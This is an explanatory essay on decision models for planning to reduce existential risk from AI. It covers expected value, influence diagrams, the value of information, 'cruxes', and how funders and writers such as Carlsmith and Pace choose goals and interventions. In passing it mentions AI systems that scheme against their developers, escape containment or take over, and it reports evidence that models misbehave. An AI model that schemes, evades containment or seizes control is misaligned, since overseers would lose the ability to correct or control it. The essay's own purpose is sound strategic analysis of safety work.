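# Decision models for planning to reduce existential risk from AI, and how they find the cruxes

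## What a decision model is and what makes an uncertainty a crux

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the concern is about systems well beyond present ones. Writers on the subject use "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and "alignment" for getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some in the field disagree, including the prominent computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that even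 superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

Anyone who takes the risk seriously has to choose what to do about it. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) name governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers as actors who could intervene. They consider interventions ranging from review boards for risky research projects to brain-computer interfaces that might help people keep pace with machines. A foundation that funds technical research has less left for policy work. Individuals face a similar tradeoff when they pick a career, since a graduate who spends ten years on policy can't also spend them on engineering.

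People trying to reduce existential risk from AI disagree about what to do, for reasons that are easy to confuse. They make different forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and whether alignment research can succeed before then. They expect different results from a given grant or law. They also have different values, such as how much weight they give to people in the distant future. Because of these differences, two funders who both put the risk at 20% can want opposite grants, and two who put it at 5% and 50% can want the same one.

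A decision model is a way to separate these reasons. Its builder writes down the options, the uncertain quantities that affect how the options turn out, the possible outcomes, and the values that determine how good or bad each outcome is. A rule then determines the choice from these inputs.

### Expected value, with two grants

Suppose a foundation has money for one grant. Option A pays for alignment research. Option B pays a policy group that campaigns for outside inspection of AI developers. The foundation is unsure whether alignment research is tractable, that is, whether extra effort produces real progress. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each is the number of percentage points by which a grant lowers the probability of catastrophe (a fall from 10% to 7% is 3 points).

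| | Research is tractable | Research is not tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, alignment research | 3 | 0.5 |
| Option B, policy group | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the foundation knew the state of the world it could read the answer off the table. It doesn't, so it needs a way to combine the columns, and the usual one is to average them by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general formula for the expected utility of an act $X$:

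$$EU(X)=\sum_{o} P_X(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the act, and $U(o)$ is its utility, a measure of how good it is. If the only outcomes are catastrophe, with utility 0, and no catastrophe, with utility 1, expected utility equals the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Ranking grants by expected utility then gives the same order as ranking them by how many percentage points they are expected to take off the probability of catastrophe, so the table doesn't need utilities.

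If alignment research is tractable with probability $p$, option A removes $3p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 2.5p$ points on average. Option B removes 1.5 points whatever $p$ is. The averages are equal at $p = 0.4$, so the foundation should fund the policy group below 0.4 and alignment research above it. At $p = 0.5$, alignment research removes 1.75 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the policy group.

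If the foundation picks research at $p = 0.5$ and the research produces nothing useful, the foundation may still have chosen well. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes the case of Joe, who works through the odds on a used car, pays for a couple of mechanical tests and buys the car. Joe made a good decision because he reasoned properly from what he knew, even if the car turns out to be defective. The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome matters more for existential risk than for cars, because a world without a catastrophe looks much the same whether a grant prevented one or there was never any danger.

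### How to read an influence diagram

Tables stop being practical once a model has more than a few uncertain quantities, so many modellers draw an influence diagram instead. In Howard and Matheson's version, a box stands for a decision and a circle for an uncertain quantity. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities there may depend on whatever is at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a box means that the decision-maker will know what is at the tail when making the decision. The arrows must not form a loop.

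The foundation's diagram has a box for the grant and circles for tractability and catastrophe. Arrows run from the grant and from tractability to catastrophe. No arrow runs from tractability to the grant, because the foundation has to choose without knowing how tractable the problem is, and none runs from the grant to tractability, because a grant doesn't change how hard the problem is.

Those missing arrows deserve the closest look, because a modeller who leaves out an arrow is claiming that one thing has no bearing on another, while drawing it only allows that it *may*. Arrows between circles don't have to represent causes. Howard and Matheson point out that the order in which a modeller conditions one probability on another is partly arbitrary, and that the laws of probability allow some arrows to be reversed.

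Barrett and Baum apply these conventions to a superintelligent AI that escapes human control, with square-cornered boxes for interventions and rounded ones for events. Their box for research review boards has a separate arrow to each way of building the dangerous system. A board might restrain a large dedicated project but have little influence over something that emerges from the existing internet. They assign no probabilities, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The diagram therefore shows where a review board would act, but ranking it against the other interventions would take numbers, or at least a judgement about which effects are larger.

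### What an answer is worth

Now draw the missing arrow from tractability to the grant, so that the foundation learns the truth before it chooses. If research is tractable it funds research and removes 3 points. If not, it funds the policy group and removes 1.5. At $p = 0.5$ that averages 2.25 points, against 1.75 without the answer. The difference, 0.5 points, is the value of information: how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. (Forecasting researchers also use the name for an entropy-based measure of how far an answer would reduce uncertainty about some target question.)

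The value of a perfect answer depends on $p$, the foundation's initial probability that research is tractable. It is $1.5p$ points below $p = 0.4$ and $1-p$ above, with a peak of 0.6 at $p = 0.4$, where the grants have equal expected value. A foundation that is already 95% sure research is tractable should pay almost nothing to find out, because it would very probably make the same grant after learning the answer.

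In a 1966 paper reprinted in the Howard and Matheson volume, Ronald Howard made the general argument that no theory can measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker if it leaves out consequences. Information theory, as Claude Shannon developed it for communications, leaves them out and measures information from probabilities alone. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information.

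He illustrated it with a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Perfect knowledge of its costs would be worth 1/96 to the company, and perfect knowledge of the rival bid 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to work out how to win the contract and what it can charge. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate values, so adding up separate values can mislead.

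No one can buy a perfect answer about alignment. Howard treated the value of a perfect answer as a ceiling on the value of any real investigation, which may be worth far less. Suppose the foundation, at $p = 0.5$, can commission a study that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whatever the true answer is. A negative verdict would lower $p$ to 0.2 and the foundation would switch to the policy group, so the study is worth 0.25 points. If the study is right only 60% of the time, a negative verdict lowers $p$ to 0.4, where the grants tie, so the study is worth nothing. Below 60%, it could not change the choice.

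Howard and Matheson get a very similar result in an invented case of a chemical that might cause cancer. A regulator can ban, restrict or permit it. Knowing exactly how much of the chemical people are exposed to would be worth $0.4 million. An imperfect exposure test on its own is worth nothing, because the regulator's best choice is to restrict the chemical whatever the result. I think AI safety research is often closer to the imperfect test.

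### Where the word "crux" comes from

People in effective altruism and AI safety took the word "crux" largely from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR teaches a method for handling disagreements called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim they also disagree about, where changing their mind about the second would change each person's mind about the first. In CFAR's example, one person favours school uniforms, partly because they believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If they would stop supporting uniforms without that belief, it is a crux. If the other person would also support uniforms if they accepted it, it is a double crux, and the two can look for evidence about it instead of repeating their conclusions.

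The method is more a craft than a theory. Sabien calls it preliminary in *Double Crux*, the version for CFAR's handbook. CFAR concedes that real beliefs often don't rest on a single support, and mentions a person with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. It also advises people to argue about actions where they can. For example, how to split the next $10,000 between research and advertising is an easier question than which matters more.

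The foundation's case shows why that advice is good. Suppose one trustee puts the probability of tractability at 0.7 and another at 0.3. They want different grants, and a clear answer about tractability would lead them to agree on one. If they put it at 0.9 and 0.5 instead, they disagree by just as much, but both probabilities are above 0.4, so both trustees would fund research.

The meaning of "crux" has since drifted in discussions of AI risk. *Finding cruxes help reality punch you in the face* uses "finding a crux" to mean finding something you could learn that would change your decision. *List your AI x-risk cruxes* instead asks readers to list uncertainties, such as whether the world could agree to pause AI development given a clear enough warning, and to say how each would shift their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

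### Decision cruxes and belief cruxes

The foundation may also be unsure whether the risk of catastrophe without any grant is 10% or 20%. Each grant removes the same share of the risk in either case. The earlier table holds if the risk is 10%, and every number in it doubles if the risk is 20%, so research then removes either 6 percentage points or 1, and the policy group removes 3.

Learning that the risk is 20% would double what is at stake in the grant, and would also double the value of a perfect answer about tractability, from 0.5 points to 1. But the grants would still tie at $p = 0.4$, and at $p = 0.5$ research would still be better, now by 3.5 points to 3. The foundation would do the same thing either way, so learning the level of risk has no value for this choice.

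The level of risk is a belief crux here because learning it would change the estimated probability of catastrophe, whether or not it also changed the best action. Tractability is a decision crux because learning it would change which action is best, and it is also a belief crux because the probability of catastrophe after a research grant depends on it.

Whether an uncertainty is a crux can depend on the rest of the model. If we add option C, a grant that removes 2 percentage points of existential risk from pandemics, the level of AI risk becomes a decision crux, even though the assumptions about AI stay the same. At 10% AI risk, the grant removes more risk than alignment research (2 points versus 1.75). At 20%, alignment research removes more (3.5 points versus 2).

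The risk level can also become a crux if it is linked to tractability. The risk might be high because alignment is hard, which would also make research less likely to be tractable. Suppose the two risk levels are equally likely, and research has a 30% chance of being tractable if the risk is 20% and a 70% chance if it is 10%. Without further news, research is still the better grant. But news that the risk is 20% lowers $p$ to 0.3, which makes the policy group the better grant, by 3 points to 2.5. This link adds only one arrow between circles on the influence diagram, which is a good reason to check which circles a modeller left unconnected.

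Confusing the kinds of crux resembles a mistake people make when arguing about whether AI safety work is worthwhile. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a stranger who promises to save everyone from hell in exchange for your wallet. Otherwise, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes there. The probability of hell is 50%, but you should still keep the wallet because the chance that handing it over would make the difference is minuscule. By the same reasoning, a high p(doom) does not by itself justify a grant. The funder needs to know how much the grant would change that probability, which is what the foundation's table shows.

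Some estimates of p(doom) do inform a choice. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of a funder of public outreach. If non-experts mostly accept that AI will arrive this century, the money may do more if it is spent on explaining why it would be hard to stop an AI from taking over. The questioner had not really seen any other p(doom) model used this way.

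### Values can be cruxes too

So far the model has had two outcomes, a simplification that requires a moral judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum mostly decline to define one, calling it a thorny moral issue that depends partly on the value of distant future generations. The one exception is their model's assumption that a superintelligence with the power to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe, even though humanity would have lost control of its own future. They say that this assumption is contestable and that they are not advocating it.

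The assumption can determine who gets a grant. Suppose that when alignment research is tractable, only 1 of the 3 points it removes leads to a future that people still run, while the other 2 lead to one run by a benevolent superintelligence. All the other points in the table lead to futures under human control. A trustee who regards the loss of control as a catastrophe credits research with at most 1 point, less than the policy group's 1.5, and so prefers the policy group at every value of $p$.

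Most people's views are probably less stark, and utilities can express that. Suppose a future under human control has a utility of 1, catastrophe has 0, and the benevolent superintelligence has some value $v$ in between. At $p = 0.5$, research is then worth $0.75 + v$ and the policy group 1.5, so research is the better grant if $v$ is above 0.75. Two trustees could agree on every forecast in the model and still want different grants because one puts $v$ at 0.9 and the other at 0.6.

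Economic models often include a parameter for how much weight to give people who do not yet exist, and this judgement works in a similar way. It can decide the choice between a grant that aims to prevent extinction and one that saves lives this year, but it matters little when choosing between two grants that both aim to prevent extinction.

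## From a high-level goal to intermediate goals to interventions

The foundation in the earlier example had only two grants to compare, but real funders start without a shortlist. The goal "reduce existential risk from AI" rules out very little, since a mathematics fellowship, a lawsuit and a newspaper column could each be an attempt at it. Planners usually get from this goal to specific interventions in layers. Values support a high-level goal, which supports several intermediate goals, each of which supports interventions that someone can fund or carry out. An intermediate goal is specific enough to suggest what to do next, but leaves open who should do it and how.

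### One grant, traced upwards

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists as a success a grant to Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tests for how well an AI model can hack. Evaluators now use Cybench to check leading models before release. (Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) The table reconstructs a chain of reasoning that could lead to such a grant.

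| Layer | In this chain | What must be true for it to serve the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Human extinction would be far worse than almost anything else | |
| High-level goal | Reduce existential risk from AI | The risk is substantial and people can change it |
| Intermediate goal | Developers and governments know what a model can do before its release | They will hold back or fix a model that proves dangerous |
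| Intervention | Pay a researcher to build a test of hacking ability | The test tracks what a model could do in a real attack, and nobody would have built an equally good one anyway |

For many people, the high-level goal is the part of the chain least open to doubt. The weight a funder gives to future generations matters most if the risk of extinction is well below 1%. If the risk is 20% this century, someone who cares only about people alive today can still want to prevent extinction.

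The belief that developers and governments will act on what they learn is less certain. If a developer sees an alarming score and releases the model anyway, nobody is safer. A government could even take the score as a reason to build such models faster.

Suppose the grant raises the chance of reaching the intermediate goal by 4 percentage points, and reaching the goal would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 points. On average, the grant then lowers that probability by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. If the funder's next-best grant lowers it by 0.1 points, the hacking test is the better choice as long as reaching the goal lowers it by more than 2.5 points. News about how developers respond to test results could easily lower the estimate of that reduction below 2.5 points, so their response is a decision crux.

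A planner finds cruxes in this model by looking for doubtful links. Doubts higher up matter more because more interventions depend on those links. If Cybench turns out to be a poor guide to real attacks, someone can build a better test, but if developers ignore test results, every grant for testing loses most of its value.

### Goals that might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, which covers the laws, norms and institutions that shape AI's effects on society. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) begins with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. The task force's report on the Soviet arsenal impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who wrote a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.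 By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

A funder in 1991 could doubt whether any senator would listen, but had little reason to doubt that guarding those warheads would make the world safer. For AI, Muehlhauser was often unsure whether reaching an intermediate goal would make the world safer. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect of reaching the goal could be positive or negative.

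He illustrated the arithmetic with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit. On average it creates 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. A funder who could get 20 units from $1 million elsewhere would make the first grant but not the second.

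Finding out how the grant would turn out is worth more if the grant might do harm. A funder who knew the outcome in advance would make the grant only in the good case and would otherwise gain 20 units by funding something else, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 units. That is 12 units better than choosing without knowing the outcome in the original case, and 32 units better if the grant might do harm.

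Open Philanthropy's grants followed a similar logic. In 2020 Muehlhauser's team had no concrete list of good intermediate goals, because its expectations were still changing too much. It paid for research into which goals would help, including at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It also supported the few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Other money went to scholarships, career advice, and training for governments and companies, which could be useful whichever goals turned out to be good.

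A year later he still called the lack of clear goals a bottleneck. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, including people with no interest in the very long-term future. But after hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people, he found little agreement even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. He advised individuals to build skills and credibility for a "crunch time" when people would make the most important decisions about AI. If this period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

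This advice also depends on a doubtful assumption, that someone who spends ten years becoming a trusted official will then know what to recommend.

### Neglected or intractable?

Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals were good, and that the work was very hard. A commenter who had helped governments make long-term decisions replied that almost nobody had tried. The commenter argued that a serious attempt would have produced things like lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or comparisons of options, and had seen very few of these. People at several research institutes had also told the commenter that this work wasn't happening.

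The reader had also found some goals fairly easily. One was to ensure that people with power over AI are equipped to make good decisions at critical moments. The reader derived specific policies from this goal, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions. There was no consensus even on making governments smarter about AI policy, in some cases because people thought it wouldn't matter much.

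The reader had a point about tractability. Private work that convinces few people is weak evidence that a problem is intractable, since outsiders can't criticise or build on work they can't see. But the reader's example is an easy case, because people can agree that officials should decide well without agreeing on what they should decide. A well-equipped official would still need to know whether a strict law would make AI safer or drive its development abroad.

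### A survey of 53 candidate goals

A more public attempt was the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned and the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. The survey went to 229 people whom the organisers had reason to consider knowledgeable, and 107 responded.

The survey defined an intermediate goal as one that is more specific and easier to act on than "reduce existential AI accident risk", but less so than a particular intervention. Rethink Priorities compared these to global health goals such as better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa.

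Respondents rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 candidate goals, and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory" (the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI well), estimated the existential risk from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI. Rethink Priorities offers a summary of the results on request, with a policy on what readers may share.

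Asking all of these questions together lets researchers look for the beliefs behind a rating. If only people who expect transformative AI within ten years support a goal, timelines may be a crux. A funder may not need to settle which theory of victory is right if people with opposing theories all support the goal.

The list is dated because the organisers ran the survey before ChatGPT came out. One of them later warned that readers might notice odd omissions, since events after the survey had created new policy opportunities.

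A critic in another forum discussion thought a survey was the wrong tool for finding good goals. The critic wanted people to reason backwards from an end such as "don't die to AI", identify the main barriers, attack one another's ideas and search widely for options. The most useful discoveries would be goals and obstacles nobody had thought of. A survey can ask for suggestions, as this one did, but respondents are unlikely to do months of new thinking to answer it.

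Backward reasoning can produce a chain that makes sense until it reaches a step nobody can take, such as a treaty no government wants. A planner can also reason forwards, starting with the people, money and political openings available now and asking which actions would improve the odds. That keeps the plan realistic, but a series of achievable steps may never come close to a world safe from AI catastrophe. A planner who reasons in both directions can check whether the two chains meet.

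The critic accepted that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that people know what others in the field think and know that others know it too. Surveys can also show where research might be useful. Suppose that, on a scale from −3 to +3, everyone rates a rule on reporting AI incidents +1, while half rate a slowdown in AI progress +3 and the other half rate it −1. Both goals average +1. A funder can back incident reporting with fairly little worry that it will do harm, but needs to resolve whatever divides the two camps before backing a slowdown. The ratings don't show which camp is right. If all 107 people learned about the subject from the same few essays, they may also share the same mistakes.

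### Carlsmith's route from the end back to the present

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) starts from two acceptable end states. In "victory", humanity avoids losing control of AI and gets the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", humanity avoids losing control but gives up some of those benefits.

He then separates the difficulty of the task from humanity's ability to cope with it. The "problem profile" consists of technical facts that nobody can change, such as which kinds of training make an AI scheme against its developers. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilisation would avoid failure. The overall chance of avoiding failure is

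$$P(\text{no failure})=\sum_i P(i)\,P(\text{no failure}\mid i)$$

where $i$ ranges over the possible problem profiles.

For example, suppose the problem has a 30% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being moderate and a 20% chance of being hard. If humanity's chance of avoiding failure is 95%, 50% and 5% in those cases respectively, its overall chance is 54.5%. A programme that raises the chance in the moderate case from 50% to 60% adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance. A programme aimed at the hard case would have to raise the chance there from 5% to 30% to add as much.

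Carlsmith argues along these lines for improving competence at the margin instead of trying to guarantee safety regardless of the technical facts. People who insist on "provably safe" AI may neglect cruder methods that are easier to implement. He also finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and objects to approaches that amount to a plan to die if it is. If the moderate case is only 20% likely and the hard case 50%, the programme for the moderate case adds 2 points and the one for the hard case adds 12.5, so the difficulty of alignment is a decision crux between the two programmes.

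To explain what competence consists of, Carlsmith uses a simplified model with two lines. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" contribute to that:

- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control over what an AI is trying to do.
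- Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the range, and forecasts where further development would put them.
- Capability restraint slows, stops or redirects development that would otherwise leave the range.

Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Cybench improves risk evaluation, which does little without restraint. Restraint is therefore the doubtful link in the Cybench chain, and a funder who shares that doubt might do better to support enforceable rules than another test.

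Holding back is harder when there are several developers, because each may take more risks for fear that another will get ahead. Shared safety research can raise the level of AI capability that all of them can handle safely, and agreements with credible checks can reduce how much a developer loses by waiting.

Carlsmith also proposes planning around "waystations", milestones short of either end state. One is a global pause in frontier AI development. Another is an AI that can safely do much of the research needed to align more powerful systems. A third is much more capable human labour, perhaps through faithful computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith says that leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, favour a pause first and then enhanced humans who could work out alignment.

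After a waystation is reached, there is still existential risk from AI to reduce. A commenter suggested reserving "endgame" for a state in which that risk is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future. In some strategies a pause may count as that state, while in others it is needed only to give research more time. Two people can therefore campaign for the same pause and disagree about when it should end.

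### Newer statements from funders

A foundation that accepts one of Carlsmith's milestones still has to find something to fund. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger described a "large" gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding an internal research team to help close it.

Funders have nevertheless become more specific about what they want. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation and acceleration and said that substantial uncertainty remained. They grouped their work under visibility into AI capabilities and risks, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity of people and institutions to respond. These headings are too broad to help choose between grants, but they include more specific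 goals, such as getting companies to adopt "if-then" policies that tie precautions to what their models can do, and getting governments to require safety practices from large developers, as California's SB 53 does.

That is a clear change from 2020, when Muehlhauser couldn't say whether tighter regulation would help or hurt. Berger and Oehlsen point to new evidence that AI models misbehave and are getting better at virology. This evidence makes the risk look more serious, but it is little help in judging whether a law would reduce that risk or push development elsewhere.

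Muehlhauser's complaint also changed between 2020, when he worried mainly about which goals were good, and 2025, when he was short of people to pursue them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, posted under his forum name, lukeprog (2025), he wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outlook had no significant project behind them. His examples included policy work in important but neglected countries and better specifications for AI models.

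Coefficient Giving has since put much more money into closing such gaps. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. To recruit founders, it published *Build something important*, a list of projects each endorsed by a grantmaker. It describes the list as far from comprehensive.

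The organisation still has no single theory of change for AI. In the CEO letter, Berger described spreading its funding across work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about how interventions link to goals, but it also lets the organisation make two grants without saying which belief would make it drop one.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance came closer to a test for cruxes. It sought research to improve "strategic clarity" and suggested asking whether any of a project's most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. The call closed in January 2026, partly so that staff could spend more time finding gaps themselves. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, launched in 2026, instead takes open applications and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be ones it wouldn't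 have known to ask for.

Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has a more explicit list of goals. According to the summary in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, the list includes data-centre certifications, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. The digest also reports that Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses partly on AI welfare, a goal that makes sense only for funders who think the interests of AI systems may matter.

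Tallinn's speed limits could conflict with the aim of keeping democracies' competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, which Berger and Oehlsen consider very important. A limit would threaten that advantage if it slowed only American companies, but might not if it also slowed Chinese ones. For anyone who shares both aims, a decision crux is therefore whether a limit could bind companies in both countries. This is close to the question about regulation that Muehlhauser could not answer in 2020.

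## Planning from a few explicit premises: Ben Pace's model

Ben Pace, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to state which beliefs his own plans depended on. In *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018), he set out four premises and the advice he took from them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people at most kinds of thinking:

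- Alignment is hard.
- Getting alignment right accounts for most of the difference between AGI going well and going badly for humanity.
- People will stay about as unsure of when AGI will arrive as they were in 2018, until it is less than two years away.
- Given that uncertainty, extra effort should go to plans that work if AGI comes soon.

Pace backed each premise mainly with a quotation. For the difficulty of alignment, he quoted a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which one character warns that a project that takes security seriously will take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. For the importance of alignment, he quoted Yudkowsky's argument that no wish is safe to make to a powerful genie unless it contains the whole of human morality, because nobody can foresee which values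 the genie will need.

The premise about timing comes from Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that researchers who can't see how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's conclusion that people can either act despite this or wait until it is too late to help much.

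Three of the four premises therefore lean on one writer. If Yudkowsky misjudged AI in some basic way, they could all fail together.

### From the premises to the advice

Pace drew six pieces of advice from the premises. The table sets each beside the premises that support it and whatever else it needs.

| Advice | Support from the premises | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Work on alignment now, or on building up the field, if you have a clear way to | Alignment is hard and matters most, and AGI may come soon | Extra work improves the odds |
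| Help intellectual progress, for example by summarising researchers' core disagreements | The same | People new to the field can help without spreading confusion |
| Build infrastructure for alignment researchers | The same | Bureaucracy or poor communication slows them down, and help arrives in time |
| Keep governments from running AI projects in the long run | Alignment matters most | Technical leaders understand alignment better and will act on it |
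| Prefer technical solutions to political ones | Very little | Technical work has better prospects, and developers will use a solution once they have it |
| Avoid subjects that are fun to argue about for social reasons | Some, from the importance of alignment | Such talk takes time from useful work and rarely informs it |

The call to work on alignment has the best support, but it still depends on a belief about tractability, which was the decision crux for the foundation choosing between two grants. If alignment is difficult, a solution is less likely to appear without extra effort, but each unit of effort is also less likely to produce one.

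On tractability, Pace thought there was plenty of useful work that was easy to do, and that people wrongly assumed only geniuses could contribute. A commenter replied that some of this work might be harmful, because a plausible but mistaken way of framing alignment can make it harder for others to think clearly. Pace answered that he had mostly stated his belief without arguing for it.

His example of good infrastructure was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university research centres get around their universities' bureaucracy. This help can produce results within months. Other ways of building a field, such as encouraging students to choose careers in it, can take decades, so they fit poorly with a plan for early AGI.

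Pace compared a government AI project to a technology company whose founders have no technical background. The founders can hire a chief technology officer, but they don't know what to test candidates for and will probably pick whoever has the most status. A commenter asked whether the Manhattan Project was an exception. Even if Pace is right about who should run a project, his comparison has no bearing on whether governments should inspect or restrain projects that companies run.

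Pace gave two examples of subjects to avoid: gossip about what Elon Musk said to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and the question of whose values to put into an AI. He called the question of values a distraction if nobody is going to solve alignment anyway. When a commenter pointed out that an AI aligned with a suicide cult would be bad for everyone else, Pace conceded that he might be wrong and that the choice of goals for early AGIs raises very important questions.

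### Are the premises a model?

The table shows that some recommendations besides the advice to do AI safety work are connected to the background assumptions, but the preference for technical solutions has almost nothing to do with them. One critic overstated this by writing that only the advice to do AI safety work had any connection to the assumptions.

Another commenter objected that Pace had listed assumptions or heuristics rather than a model. Pace agreed that he had used the word loosely. He had originally called the premises four models, and he edited the post to call them four parts of one model. He said he had singled them out because they felt like cruxes. Someone could change his mind about one piece of advice without affecting the rest, but he would change most of the advice if he changed his mind about a premise.

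This claim holds better for some premises than for others. If Pace learned that alignment was easy, he would have much less reason to work on it, summarise disagreements about it or build infrastructure for it. He could also worry less about government projects, since their leaders wouldn't need to understand much. If he learned instead that everyone would get a clear warning ten years before AGI, he could put off some urgent work and spend more on training newcomers. But he would have no new reason to trust government projects, to prefer political solutions or to gossip.

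The premises also contain no quantities. They leave the reader to work out what affects what, which an influence diagram would show even without numbers. "Alignment is hard" could mean that careful projects take 50% longer or that they almost always fail, and these two readings support different plans. If careful projects take longer, a careless rival could finish first, which is a reason to work on agreements between developers.

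### Technical work or politics

Pace preferred technical solutions because his impression was that humanity has a better record of finding them. He noted that computer science, engineering and mathematics seem to progress faster than macroeconomics, political theory and international relations. He admitted he had nothing strong to back this up.

A commenter thought the comparison was misplaced. People who choose politics over technical safety work would mostly lobby or campaign, so the progress of political theory is weak evidence of their prospects. The argument also applies equally to every problem, so it can't show that AI in particular needs technical work.

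Nuclear war was the commenters' main test case. One called it fundamentally a problem of international relations, and the existential risk that humanity has managed best so far. Others replied that humanity's survival may owe more to luck than to management, and that nobody would be alive to notice if management had failed completely. A later commenter pointed out that scientists' work on nuclear winter helped persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals, a case where technical work reduced the risk by influencing politics.

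The most developed objection concerned "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. Even if researchers found a way to contain an oracle safely, other people would still have reasons to let their own AIs out. Someone replied that every serious researcher on oracles already knew this, and that they were really asking whether a group with the only oracle could use a six-month lead to save the world. The objector couldn't find that assumption in the published papers. Even if the reply is right, much of the objection stands, because keeping a monopoly for six months is a political achievement.

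Pace publicly debated the researcher Richard Ngo about how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy, which led to a better foundation for Pace's view. Pace was pessimistic, and said he had spent only 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career. They did not find a double crux during the event, but according to Ngo they later traced much of the disagreement to where the bottleneck lies. Pace thought people would probably not find a technical solution, but would probably implement it well if they did. Ngo thought people would probably find one, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, which had perhaps a 50% chance of happening.

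In its simplest form, the disagreement is about two factors:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{solution})\times P(\text{good implementation}\mid\text{solution})$$

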